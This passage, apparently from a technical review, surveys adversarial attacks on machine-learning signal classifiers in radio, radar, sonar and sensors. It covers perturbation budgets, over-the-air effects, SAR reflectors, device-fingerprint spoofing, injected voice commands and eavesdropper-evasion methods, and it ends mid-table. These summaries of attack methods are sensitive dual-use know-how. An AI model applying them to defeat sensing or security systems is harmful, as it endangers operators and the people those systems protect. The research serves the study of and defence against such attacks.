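Ordinary PGD hardly did better than Gaussian noise. Saini and colleagues traced this to the decoder, which refines its estimates in ten rounds. Each of the early rounds shrank the gradient by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred, leaving almost none for the attack to use. They then tried two other losses. One summed the errors after every round, so that the early rounds still supplied a usable gradient. The other left out the decoder and targeted the network's bit estimates directly.

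The second loss worked best. On the larger receiver, with perturbations computed for one set of radio channels and used on another, about half of all message blocks failed at a PSR of −10 dB. The first loss needed −5 dB for the same effect, and plain jamming with Gaussian noise needed −1.5 dB, about seven times the power of the best attack.

At −12 dB, the second loss made 23 percent of blocks fail on unfamiliar channels, while the first made only 0.014 percent fail and Gaussian noise had no visible effect. When the attacker knew the exact channel, both losses made nearly every block fail. The power was the same in every case, so a claim that a receiver withstands a given PSR means little unless it specifies the attack and what the attacker knows.

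Saini and colleagues ran the tests at 5 dB of energy per message bit relative to the noise. With error-correction coding, each transmitted symbol carried one message bit, so the SNR was also roughly 5 dB, and a PSR of −10 dB corresponded to a PNR of about −5 dB. By the 2018 rule, the perturbation was imperceptible, although half of the messages were lost. The simulation added the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect timing. Saini and colleagues present the result as a weakness of the receiver model, not as a practical over-the-air attack.

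### Comparing PNRs at different SNRs

How large a perturbation a PNR limit allows relative to the signal depends on the SNR, because PSR = PNR − SNR in decibels. The dataset that Sadeghi and Larsson used has SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. A limit of PNR ≤ 1, or 0 dB, therefore allows perturbations up to 20 dB above the signal at the lowest SNR, but only up to 18 dB below it at the highest. At −20 dB SNR, the perturbation can have a hundred times the power of the signal, so a misclassification is not surprising.

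The classifier's accuracy without an attack also changes with the SNR. At very low SNRs, the classifier is often wrong anyway, so an attacker has little to gain. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) reports that its defence was almost 20 percent more accurate than an undefended network at a PNR of 0 dB. At another SNR, the same PNR would mean a different perturbation strength relative to the signal, so the same improvement cannot be assumed. A curve of accuracy against PNR is easier to interpret alongside the accuracy without an attack and the accuracy under Gaussian noise of the same power, both at the same SNR.

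Papers also differ in what they count as signal power. Saini and colleagues leave the noise out, whereas Yuan and Sahay include it. Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, compute the PNR by dividing the perturbation's power by the received power, which contains both signal and noise, and then adding the SNR in decibels. The identity requires the signal power alone, so their result is too low by 10 log₁₀(1 + 1/SNR) decibels, with the SNR as a plain ratio:

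| SNR | PSR when the PNR is 0 dB | Error if the signal power includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | +20 dB | 20.0 dB |
| −10 dB | +10 dB | 10.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 0.4 dB |
| 18 dB | −18 dB | 0.1 dB |

The error is negligible for strong signals, but one of the two datasets that Yang and Sahay used goes down to an SNR of −20 dB. At that level, a perturbation with a reported PNR of 0 dB would actually have a hundred times the power of the noise.

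SNR can refer to different quantities. Flowers and colleagues use E_s/N₀, the energy per symbol divided by the noise power per hertz of bandwidth. With 8 samples per symbol, this is 9 dB higher than the ratio of signal power to noise power across the whole recorded band, so a PNR calculated from it is also 9 dB higher. The abbreviation PNR is also used differently in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026), where it stands for "peak noise ratio" and compares the perturbation with the signal, which makes it a kind of PSR.

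## What survives the air, the hardware and the converter

An attacker who alters a file controls the exact numbers that the model receives, while one who transmits a perturbation controls only what leaves the antenna. On the way to the model, the perturbation passes through several stages that can change its size or shape. In compact form, the model receives

z = N(Q(g · F(h_s ⊛ s + h_a ⊛ a + w))).

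Here s is the legitimate signal, a is the perturbation as the attacker's amplifier sends it, and w is noise. Convolution (⊛) with h_s and h_a models the two paths through the air. F is the receiver's filter, g its gain, Q the converter and N the normalisation in software. A sent budget limits a, while a received budget limits h_a ⊛ a or, further along, the change in z. Converting between the two budgets requires knowing every stage in between.

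### The attacker's amplifier

Above a certain level, an amplifier flattens a waveform's peaks, which distorts the perturbation and spills power into neighbouring frequencies. A perturbation whose peaks have ten times its mean power therefore needs a much larger amplifier than its mean power alone would require, so an attacker has reason to limit the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) as well as the power.

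Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *AIR*, set both limits in a simulated attack on DeepReceiver, a neural network that recovers 32 message bits from 448 IQ samples:

mean |δ|² ≤ ε, and max |δ|² / mean |δ|² ≤ β.

Together the two limits cap the power of each sample at εβ, so the attacker can no longer concentrate the whole change in a few samples. With a PAPR of 2 dB, the value used in the main tests, no sample can exceed 1.26 times the root-mean-square amplitude.

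To enforce the limits, the program clips the perturbation's amplitude to √(β · mean power) and then rescales it to the chosen power. One round of clipping leaves the PAPR slightly above β, because clipping also lowers the mean power. FGSM perturbations need no clipping, because all their samples have the same power, which gives a PAPR of 0 dB, the lowest possible value. That figure applies only at the sample points, and the continuous wave that the antenna sends will usually have higher peaks between them.

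With a strong signal and no attack, DeepReceiver got about one bit in 100,000 wrong. A universal perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB raised the error rate above 5 percent. Attacks did more damage when Chen and colleagues allowed a higher PAPR, but they still worked at a PAPR of 0 dB, so a modest amplifier weakens this attack but doesn't prevent it.

The simulated channel multiplied the perturbation by a constant, so the received power was a fixed multiple of the sent power and the PAPR stayed the same. Limits on the sent and received perturbation are therefore equivalent in that channel. Echoes would change the PAPR on the way. When the attacker adds the perturbation to its own transmission, as in the defence by Yuan and Sahay, the amplifier has to handle the sum of the two signals, so the relevant PAPR is that of the sum.

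### Distance, echoes and the receiver's filter

In open space, an attacker who doubles their distance from the receiver needs four times the power (6 dB more) for the same effect. Giechaskiel and colleagues include this rule in their model. Suppose a transmitter is 100 metres from the receiver, an attacker with a similar antenna is 10 metres away, and the attack needs a received PSR of −20 dB. The shorter path gives the attacker a 20 dB advantage, so a ten-thousandth of the transmitter's power is enough. From a kilometre away, the same attack would need as much power as the transmitter uses. A received PSR therefore measures the sensitivity of the model under attack, while the transmit power an attacker needs also depends on both distances to the receiver.

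The channel also rotates the signal's phase and adds echoes. A rotation leaves the power unchanged but can push a perturbation past an L∞ limit, because an FGSM step of (ε, ε) in I and Q may arrive as (1.41ε, 0). An echo with half the amplitude of the direct path can raise a peak to 1.5 times its height or cancel half of it.

In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) set maximums for the energy of the sent waveform and for the bit error rate that the legitimate user experiences at the receiver. They attacked fingerprinting models for 1,000 devices (500 Wi-Fi transmitters and 500 aircraft beacons) and a modulation classifier with 24 classes. The attacker repeats a short waveform, optimised over many signals so that it does not depend on exact timing or on one particular message.

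The device signals were real recordings, but the attacker's channel was simulated with Rayleigh fading, in which many echoes make a signal's strength and phase vary at random. Without fading, the attack cut the modulation classifier's accuracy from 60 percent to about 20 percent. With fading and little path loss, it halved accuracy. For the ten Wi-Fi devices that the fingerprinting model recognised best, accuracy fell in some cases from 70 to 20 percent. Restuccia and colleagues could not report bit error rates on these fixed datasets, so the results do not show whether the attacks would have met the limit at the receiver.

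In a second attack, the attacker tries to imitate another device by passing its own readable signal through a filter with only four or eight coefficients. This limits the changes to ones that resemble a slight hardware defect or an echo. The attack still imitated three of the well-recognised devices in 28, 35 and 62 percent of attempts.

After the signal travels through the air, the receiver filters out frequencies outside the expected band. DeepReceiver's signals have eight samples per symbol and occupy about 19 percent of the sampled band. If a perturbation spread its power evenly over the whole sampled band, a filter fitted to the signal would remove 81 percent of that power, a reduction of about 7 dB. Perturbations that flip from one sample to the next lose much of their power. An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the gradient calculation and put the perturbation's power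 in frequencies that the filter passes.

### Two radios in a room

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, transmitted perturbations between two software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software. The radios were 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart and used a 10 MHz band around 5 GHz. At ten million samples per second, there is no time to run PGD on each signal, so the researchers prepared universal perturbations and class-specific ones, one for each modulation scheme. They found it crucial to rotate the signals' phases at random while computing the perturbations.

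The 4-foot link lowered the classifier's accuracy, compared with simulated signals, by 5.4 percent without an attack and by 3.7 percent with one, so sending the signal over the air did not weaken the attack. Sandler and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier's training, which used only simulated data. At longer distances, the signal weakened by 11.8 dB and in one test lost its direct path, but accuracy changed by less than 1 percent with or without the attack. Gaussian noise of the same power as the attack had little effect on accuracy.

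These conditions were favourable. One radio sent the signal and the perturbation together, so both weakened equally with distance and the PSR stayed constant. For the 24-class test, the researchers transmitted only signals with an SNR above 25 dB. A cable synchronised the radios' clocks, which prevented the steady phase drift between independent radios.

In another test, a separate radio sent the perturbation with random delays, and the attack became only moderately weaker. This is closer to what an outside attacker would do, but only two radios were available, so the one that sent the legitimate signal also had to receive it. The experiments show that perturbations can survive a short, clean link, but they provide little evidence about long distances, weak signals or unsynchronised equipment.

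A separate simulation suggests that noise could be the larger obstacle. Sandler and colleagues added Gaussian noise after the perturbation, as a channel would. As the noise grew, the universal and class-specific attacks, the ones an attacker can send in real time, lost all their advantage over plain noise. PGD perturbations still worked when the noise was as strong as they were.

Newer over-the-air measurements seem to be rare. Among the attacks described earlier, Ma and colleagues altered spectrograms in 2025, and Saini and colleagues simulated their receivers in 2026. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests a defence for modulation classifiers on altered dataset samples, with no channel, filter or converter between the attack and the classifier. Its adversarial training uses an L∞ budget of 0.16, which corresponds to a PSR of at most −13 dB if the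 samples have a mean power of 1.

Even a study that collects its data with real radios may not measure the effects of their hardware. *SATversary* (2025), which uses gradient descent to compute jamming signals against satellite fingerprinting, discusses an earlier study that collected its data with software radios. That study introduced all the device imperfections in software and did not measure the radios' own effect.

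### Gain control

Automatic gain control, which adjusts a receiver's amplification to the strength of its input, does not affect PSR or PNR but changes the perturbation's size in volts or as a fraction of full scale. It also keeps the signal range roughly proportional to the full-scale range. The accelerometer described earlier had a fixed range, which is why its two budgets of 1 percent differed by a factor of a hundred.

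A strong perturbation also lowers the gain. At a PSR of −20 dB it adds 1 percent to the total power, and the gain hardly changes. At 0 dB it doubles the power, so a gain control that keeps the total power constant reduces the legitimate signal to 71 percent of its usual amplitude at the converter. If the control reacts slowly, an attacker might also send a burst just before the signal starts, so that the gain is still too low when the signal arrives. A budget that covers only the signal's duration would not count that burst.

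### A perturbation smaller than one step

A 12-bit converter has 4,096 levels, so a perturbation of 1 percent of full scale is about 41 steps, and rounding hardly affects it. If the signal uses only a hundredth of full scale, a perturbation of 1 percent of the signal's range is 0.41 of a step.

| Converter | Levels | 1% of full scale | 1% of a signal that uses a hundredth of full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
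| 8-bit | 256 | 2.6 steps | 0.026 steps |
| 12-bit | 4,096 | 41 steps | 0.41 steps |
| 16-bit | 65,536 | 655 steps | 6.6 steps |

The effect of a perturbation of 0.41 of a step depends on where the attacker adds it. If the attacker adds it to recorded values, which are whole numbers, and the software rounds the result, the perturbation disappears. If the attacker adds it to the voltage before conversion, it disappears only when the voltage stays on the same side of the threshold between two levels. For example, a steady voltage in the middle of a step is half a step from the next threshold, so adding 0.41 of a step doesn't change the recorded value.

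A voltage that moves up and down across many steps, however, is equally likely to be anywhere within a step at any instant, so a perturbation of 0.41 steps carries it over a threshold 41 percent of the time. Those samples change by a whole step and the rest don't change, so the average change is 0.41 steps. The perturbation survives on average, with some added randomness, but the largest change to a single sample is more than twice the original limit.

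Noise does the same for a steady voltage. When a voltage in the middle of a step has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step, the push of 0.41 makes it cross the upper threshold more often than the lower one. The average recorded value then rises by almost exactly 0.41 of a step. Engineers sometimes add noise to preserve such small differences, a technique called dither.

The accelerometer's budget of 0.0004 g, for example, was 0.41 of a step for a 12-bit converter, but its resting noise of 0.005 g is about five steps. Rounding would therefore not remove the perturbation, and a model that combines many samples could still react to it. In a linear model with 256 equally weighted inputs, changes of 0.41 of a step that all push the output the same way add up to 105 steps, while independent noise of five steps per sample typically adds up to 80.

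Giechaskiel and colleagues define security in terms of individual readings, so this would not count as a successful attack under their definition. Their definition is sensible for a thermostat that acts on each reading, but a classifier that takes in a whole window needs a stricter one.

### Saturation and signals that should not get through

At the other end of the range, the converter saturates, giving the same number for any voltage above its highest level. This resembles the clipping in attack software, but saturation acts on the sum of signal, perturbation and noise, so an attacker who does not know the signal in advance cannot tell which parts of the perturbation will be lost.

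Saturation can also help the attacker by turning a perturbation with an average of zero into a shift in the reading. Many converters have protective diodes that hold the input between zero and the supply voltage. Suppose the true voltage is 3.2 volts, the upper limit is 3.3, and an attacker adds a fast square wave of ±0.3 volts. Ideal diodes would let the voltage alternate between 3.3 and 2.9, with an average of 3.1. If the circuit then smooths out the fast oscillation, the reading is 0.1 volts too low, or about 124 steps of a 12-bit converter with a range of 3.3 volts.

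Amplifiers inside the receiver can have a similar effect. Their output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input, and the square of a fast sine wave has a constant part:

sin²(ωt) = ½ − ½ cos(2ωt).

If the attacker slowly varies the strength of a fast wave, this constant part varies with it, and the converter records the slow variation as if it came from the sensor. The converter's sampling stage should filter out these waves, but its cut-off is often far too high. One 8-bit converter that Giechaskiel and colleagues examined takes at most 40,000 samples per second, yet its sampling stage passes frequencies up to about 2.7 MHz.

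They demonstrated the effect on a smartphone by feeding a signal through a cable into its headphone jack. The signal carried the spoken command "OK Google, turn on the flashlight" at frequencies between 25 MHz and 2.4 GHz, far above any that an audio recording can contain. The wake phrase worked at all 26 frequencies they tried and the full command at 23, or 25 with a stronger signal. In such cases the transmitted and recorded perturbations have different frequencies, so a limit on the recorded audio does not directly limit what the attacker transmits.

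The injected signal did not always keep its shape. A 1 kHz test tone came through almost intact on a 200 MHz wave, with a similarity score above 0.98, but on a 25 MHz wave the score was below 0.55. An attack that needs a precise waveform, rather than just a disturbed reading, would have to allow for this distortion.

Normalisation is the last stage. If the software normalises each window separately, it removes any constant offset, such as the 0.1 volts above, and any constant change in gain. If it uses the same fixed constants for every window, both changes reach the model.

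### Sound that has to travel through water

Instead of correcting a digital perturbation for what happens on the way, an attacker can compute it through the physics from the start. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, simulated a submarine that tries to pass an underwater microphone. A nearby loudspeaker emits an interfering sound f(t), and a neural network classifies spectrograms of what the microphone hears. The sound pressure u follows the wave equation

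∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t) · δ(x − xᵢ) + g(t) · δ(x − xₛ),

where c is the speed of sound and g(t) is the submarine's own noise. Here δ is not a perturbation but a function that places each source at a point, the loudspeaker at xᵢ and the submarine at xₛ. The attacker chooses f to raise the network's loss and can influence the microphone only through this equation.

Because the equation is linear, the sound at the microphone is a fixed matrix times f plus another fixed matrix times g. Bassett and colleagues computed these matrices once and reused them instead of simulating the water again at each step of the optimisation, which made each step roughly 70 to 140 times faster.

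The networks had to distinguish tones of up to 400 Hz, which represented the submarine, from higher tones. The attack lowered the accuracy of three networks from 96–98 percent to almost zero. The interfering sound had a tenth of the amplitude of the submarine's tone in one example and about a twentieth in another. The loudspeaker was 71 metres from the microphone and the submarine was 79 metres away, so the ratio of the two amplitudes should have been nearly the same at the microphone as at the sources. A more distant loudspeaker would have needed more power.

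No norm limited the perturbation. The program started from silence, checked every ten steps whether the network had made a mistake, and stopped when it found one or after 100 steps. This usually kept the sounds small but did not guarantee a maximum size. Bassett and colleagues limited the sound to between 100 and 6,000 Hz to suit a real loudspeaker. With 6,000 time steps per second, the simulation could not represent anything above 3,000 Hz, so only the lower limit had any effect.

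The attacker also knew the exact background noise in each recording, which nobody at sea would know in advance. Bassett and colleagues leave it to future research to find perturbations that work for any noise.

### Reflectors on a tank

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. Changing the pixels directly would require access to the radar's computers, but an attacker on the ground can change the scene by placing metal objects that reflect radar waves and appear as bright spots in the image. The limit on the perturbation is then a limit on the number, size and position of those objects.

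Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, simulated adding up to three reflectors to each vehicle. Seven numbers, each with a minimum and a maximum, describe a reflector, including its brightness, length, position and orientation. An earlier attack had placed reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, where they would return almost no signal, so Ye and colleagues added a term to the optimisation that pulls reflectors onto the vehicle. Their attack succeeded more often than the earlier one when they deleted any reflector off the vehicle before testing. This deletion penalised the earlier attack, which had not been designed to keep its reflectors on the vehicle.

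Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, set the budget in hardware. Their attacker has a fixed number of corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates 30 centimetres on a side, and does not know from which direction the radar will look. The program chooses positions and angles that work on average over many directions. For four reflectors, that means optimising only 13 numbers. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors:

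| Reflectors | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 3, optimised | 40.7% |
| 4, random positions and tilts | 7.4% |
| 4, optimised | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | 82.2% |

The random placement kept the four reflectors facing different quarters of the horizon, so the difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent comes from the optimisation, not from the presence of bright spots alone.

It is less certain how bright a reflector of a given size would appear in the images. The dataset's brightness scale is arbitrary, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume a value for the reflector's peak, which they set at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. A corner reflector's returned power grows with the fourth power of its side length, so if real reflectors returned a quarter of the assumed power, the attacker would need sides about 41 percent longer. Lemeire and colleagues also point out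 that nobody has yet validated such an attack with a real radar flight.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, took a different approach and warped the finished radar image. Nine control points determine the warp. The central one, on the vehicle, may move only a little, while the eight in the background may move further. The attack fooled eight networks in an average of 79 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for PGD. Zhang and colleagues judged its visibility with three measures of similarity between the original and the altered image:

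| Measure | Warping attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is closer) | 30.1 dB | 31.5 dB |
| Structural similarity (1 means identical) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Perceptual distance from a neural network (lower is closer) | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the full pixel range with the root-mean-square change, so a limit on it is an ordinary L2 limit in other units. A value of 30.1 dB means a typical change of 3.1 percent of the range, or about 8/255. The warping attack ranks behind four of the eight alternatives on this measure, but first on the other two, which give more weight to structure. Even so, its structural similarity is only 0.57, where 1 means identical images, so "imperceptible" overstates how well the change is hidden.

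These scores matter if an analyst compares the image with an earlier one of the same scene. Lemeire and colleagues doubt that visual subtlety matters so much in radar, because people find these images hard to read and rely on software. They add that neither a small norm nor a high structural similarity ensures that an image is consistent with the physics of radar. Four reflectors leave conspicuous bright spots, but someone could build and place them. The warped image may look closer to the original, but Zhang and colleagues concede that producing it physically "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method.

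Some digital attacks could never be carried out through the sensor. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, studied a home radar that recognises hand gestures. They consider attackers who interfere when the radar creates its frames, while the frames travel to a server, or just before the network reads them. In one attack, they changed the network's answer by altering only the padding, which the software adds to bring short recordings up to 50 frames. No reflector or radio wave could do this, because the padding does not exist until the radar has finished measuring.

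## Unnoticed because the signal still does its job

If a radio message arrives intact, nobody at the receiving end has a reason to suspect a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) therefore calls a perturbation of a communication signal imperceptible if the receiver can remove it, for example with its filter or its error-correcting code, so that the bit error rate (BER) stays close to normal. This definition sets no explicit limit on the perturbation's norm or power ratio.

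For radar, they suggest a similar test based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a curve that plots the share of real targets a radar detects against its rate of false alarms. A perturbation would count as imperceptible if it hardly moved the curve. Neither version of the test specifies how close to normal the result must be. A radar limited to one false alarm in a million works at the extreme end of its curve, where it could lose many detections without much change to the curve as a whole.

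In this kind of work, the attacker is usually the sender. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller describe a jammer that listens for BPSK, the modulation scheme in which many packets begin, and transmits interference as soon as it detects it. The sender perturbs its own signal so that the jammer's classifier mistakes it for QPSK, while the intended receiver still decodes it as BPSK. The receiver knows the scheme in advance, so it doesn't need a classifier that the perturbation could fool. *Targeted adversarial examples against RF deep classifiers* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Morman, 2019) confirmed this difference on recorded Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee signals, with an attack that misled a neural network but not a classical demodulator.

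### Three places to start an attack

How much the bit-error condition restricts an attacker depends on where the perturbation enters. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three cases.

An attacker with direct access changes the numbers at the input of the eavesdropper's classifier. The perturbation is never transmitted, so it doesn't affect the intended receiver, however large it is. Requiring that the signal still do its job therefore doesn't limit the perturbation's size, and the limit has to be set another way.

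In what Flowers and colleagues call self-protection, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. The requirement that the signal still do its job is strictest here. The perturbation and the signal travel together, so the sender cannot use distance to disturb the eavesdropper while sparing the intended receiver. The perturbation also uses power that could have gone into the message.

In the last case, cover, a separate device sends the perturbation. The effect on the link depends on the device's position and antenna direction. One such device could protect several small battery-powered transmitters, but it usually cannot align its perturbation with their signals sample by sample, so the perturbation must work at any time shift.

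### Why dense schemes leave less room

Flowers and colleagues measured how much extra power self-protection requires, in a simulation with FGSM, a noisy channel and an ordinary, perfectly synchronised receiver. At a PSR of −8 dB, where the perturbation has 16 percent of the signal's power, a BPSK transmitter needed about 2 dB more power, or roughly 60 percent, to reach the BER it would have had at an SNR of 10 dB without the attack. (SNR here is again energy per symbol over noise.) An eavesdropper with a very clear signal was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still identified the scheme correctly in 20 percent of cases. Reducing that to zero took a PSR of −4 dB and about 4 dB of extra power. For QPSK, bringing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20 percent also took 4 dB of extra power.

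For 8-PSK and 16-QAM, a PSR of −8 dB or more caused bit errors even without noise. More transmit power cannot fix these errors, because the perturbation grows with the signal. With 16-QAM, about 16 percent of bits were wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and 25 percent at 0 dB. At the same BER, an unaltered but noisier signal would have been harder for the eavesdropper to classify than these strongly perturbed ones, so the sender could have hidden the modulation scheme better by lowering the transmit power.

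The reason lies in the spacing of the symbols. A receiver picks the symbol closest to the point it measures, and makes an error when noise and perturbation together carry that point more than halfway to a neighbour. At a fixed average power, schemes with more symbols have to pack them more tightly. With the average power per symbol set to 1, the distances are:

| Scheme | Bits per symbol | Half the distance to the nearest neighbour | PSR that can cause an error without noise |
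|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| QPSK | 2 | 0.71 | −3 dB |
| 8-PSK | 3 | 0.38 | −8.3 dB |
| 16-QAM | 4 | 0.32 | −10 dB |
| 64-QAM | 6 | 0.15 | −16.2 dB |

The last column assumes that the perturbation points straight at the neighbouring symbol and that all of it passes the receiver's filter. This is idealised, but it fits the experiments. A perturbation at −8 dB is well below the limits for BPSK and QPSK but above those for 8-PSK and 16-QAM.

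The same geometry roughly predicts the extra power needed. FGSM splits its perturbation evenly between I and Q. With a simple rectangular pulse and a PSR of −8 dB, the perturbation can move a symbol by at most 0.28 along each axis. That leaves 72 percent of the margin for BPSK and 60 percent for QPSK, so restoring the full margin takes 2.9 dB more power for BPSK and 4.4 dB for QPSK. The measured increases, 2 and 4 dB, are slightly lower, presumably because not every sample of the perturbation pushes the symbol towards an error.

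Errors in the eavesdropper's timing and tuning weakened the attack further. At a PSR of −12 dB, shifting the eavesdropper's window by four samples, or half a symbol, raised its accuracy by as much as 20 percent. Small errors in its estimate of the carrier frequency raised accuracy by about 10 percent. An eavesdropper makes such errors because it has to find the signal on its own. A sender who checks only the BER can therefore easily overestimate how well the signal is hidden.

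### Putting bit errors into the objective

FGSM ignores the message, and the sender finds out afterwards how many bits it has cost. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, included the errors in the attack itself. Their transmitter looks for an altered signal x̄ that maximises

E[ L(θ, x̄ + z₂, s) − λ · e(x̄ + z₁, w) ].

L is the eavesdropper's loss for the true scheme s, and e is the share of the message bits w that the receiver decodes incorrectly. z₁ is the noise at the receiver, z₂ is the noise at the eavesdropper, and E is the average over both. λ sets the weight given to bit errors.

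The error count e changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Hameed and colleagues estimated one by adding a small random pattern to the signal, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing the decoder's errors in the two cases. They averaged the result over 400 patterns. In a variant that needs no λ, they removed from each step the part that would change the BER:

g − ⟨g, d⟩ d,

where g is the gradient of the eavesdropper's loss and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, in which the BER rises fastest. This worked about as well as a large λ.

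Hameed and colleagues also kept the ordinary L2 limit in both versions, because the attack worked better with it. In most tests the limit was 3 for blocks of 128 symbols, which is 7 percent of the block's energy, or a PSR of −11.5 dB. They also rescaled each altered signal so that its total power did not rise.

With the L2 limit alone and an SNR of 20 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy dropped from 99.6 to 7 percent on QPSK and from 98.6 to 1.7 percent on 8-PSK. On BPSK, it dropped only from 100 to 76 percent. BPSK was among the hardest schemes to disguise, even though it leaves the most room for a perturbation.

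As Hameed and colleagues raised the L2 limit from 1 to 6, or from −21 to −5.5 dB in PSR, the eavesdropper's average accuracy fell, but the bit error rates of 16-QAM and 64-QAM became large. BPSK and QPSK had no bit errors anywhere in that range, partly because of an error-correcting code. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, including bit errors in the objective gave roughly the same protection with far fewer errors, although 64-QAM still did much worse than without a perturbation.

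A stronger code solved even that problem. With one message bit for every two transmitted bits, instead of two for every three, 64-QAM had no errors at SNRs of 16 dB and above. Each symbol then carries a quarter less data, a reduction that the BER does not measure.

Training can also make the eavesdropper harder to fool. Hameed and colleagues trained the eavesdropper's network on signals at many SNRs, starting with the clearest and gradually adding noisier ones. The network then recognised more than 60 percent of signals, even when the attacker knew exactly what the eavesdropper received. Larger perturbations lowered its accuracy again but caused many more bit errors.

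### A jammer on the sender's side

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"*, simulated the cover case. Their eavesdropper only has to decide whether a transmission is present, and a friendly jammer tries to make it report noise. The jammer looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, so that the eavesdropper reports noise and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P_max.

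This problem does not include bit errors, so Kim and colleagues measured the BER at each power level and chose the highest P_max that met a target. For QPSK at an SNR of 3 dB, meeting a target BER of 15 percent required a PNR of at most −8 dB, and at that limit the eavesdropper mistook 65 percent of transmissions for noise. The target is lenient, since it is nearly twice the theoretical BER of about 8 percent for QPSK without error correction at that SNR.

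Kim and colleagues found that 16-QAM took less power to conceal than QPSK because it looks more like noise. But the perturbation caused more bit errors in 16-QAM, because its symbols lie closer together. Gaussian noise from the jammer hardly fooled the eavesdropper, and in one case adding more noise made the transmission easier to detect.

Moving the jammer closer to the eavesdropper and further from the receiver improved both results. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal cannot achieve this. The simulation gave the jammer an unrealistic advantage by computing each perturbation from the exact signal the eavesdropper received, including noise.

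### Networks that learn what the decoder can repair

Hameed and colleagues had to run a decoder many times for every step of their attack. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a small neural network to alter signals instead. Once trained, it turns a clean signal into an altered one in a single pass. Training minimises a combined loss:

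L_total = α · L_adv + β · L_comm + γ · L_pwr, with α + β + γ = 1,

L_adv = −log(1 − p_s),

L_comm = BER × |S − S′|,

L_pwr = E_p / E_s.

Here α, β and γ are weights, and p_s is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true scheme. S and S′ are the symbols before and after the change. E_p and E_s are the energies of the perturbation and the signal, so L_pwr is the PSR as a plain ratio.

L_comm gets around the BER's missing gradient by multiplying the BER by the distance between the symbols, which has a gradient. The distance gives the direction of the correction, and the BER determines its strength. If the decoder recovers every bit, L_comm is zero no matter how far the symbols have moved. L_comm is therefore close to a mathematical version of the functional definition, and only L_pwr discourages large changes that cause no bit errors.

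DelVecchio and colleagues trained networks with and without a Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four message bits and can correct one wrong bit in each group of seven. On QPSK signals, the network trained with the code reached a BER of one in a thousand at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower. Some of that gain comes from the code itself, so they also added the code to signals from a network trained without it. Compared with that network, training with the code still improved communication by roughly 25 percent. The network learned from the decoded bits, without being given the code's rules, to make changes that the code could repair.

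The eavesdropper's accuracy rose slightly in this comparison. In another comparison, where the BER was about equal, the network trained with the code hid the signal better. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced bit errors but made the eavesdropper more accurate, and the same trade-off appeared for every scheme and code tested. The weights only set priorities, so the method does not guarantee any particular BER.

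### A Wi-Fi router that hides movement

A person moving through a room changes how radio waves travel between a Wi-Fi router and a nearby device. A neural network on the device can use these changes to tell whether someone is walking, sitting or falling. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAW, a system that lets the router prevent this recognition and needs no information about the neural network.

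Each Wi-Fi packet starts with a known training signal, which the receiving device uses to estimate the radio channel. GRAW perturbs only this training signal. But the device also uses the channel estimate to decode the packet's data, so a perturbation that is too strong causes packet loss.

GRAW computes its perturbation as the movement happens and cannot know how strong the later parts will be. It therefore scales each new part using the signals sent so far:

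Bᵢ = r · B̄ᵢ · ‖x₁…ᵢ‖ / ‖B̄₁…ᵢ‖,

where B̄ᵢ is the perturbation before scaling, x is the training signal, and r is the target amplitude ratio. The norms cover everything up to step i. The ratio can be off at the start of a movement, but over a whole activity the average mismatch was below 5 percent on all three datasets.

The study uses PSR to mean the average ratio of amplitudes, not of powers. Under the usual conversion for amplitudes, −4 dB means that the perturbation averages 63 percent of the training signal's amplitude. This average doesn't show whether the perturbation comes in strong bursts. One that is present only a tenth of the time, at a constant level, has ten times the average power of a steady one with the same average amplitude. GRAW's perturbations are fairly steady, and Kim and colleagues give this as one reason it disturbs the link less than other attacks.

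They tested GRAW over the air with two software-defined radios, packets of 1,000 bytes and five activities:

| PSR (amplitude) | Effect on activity recognition | BER | Packets received correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
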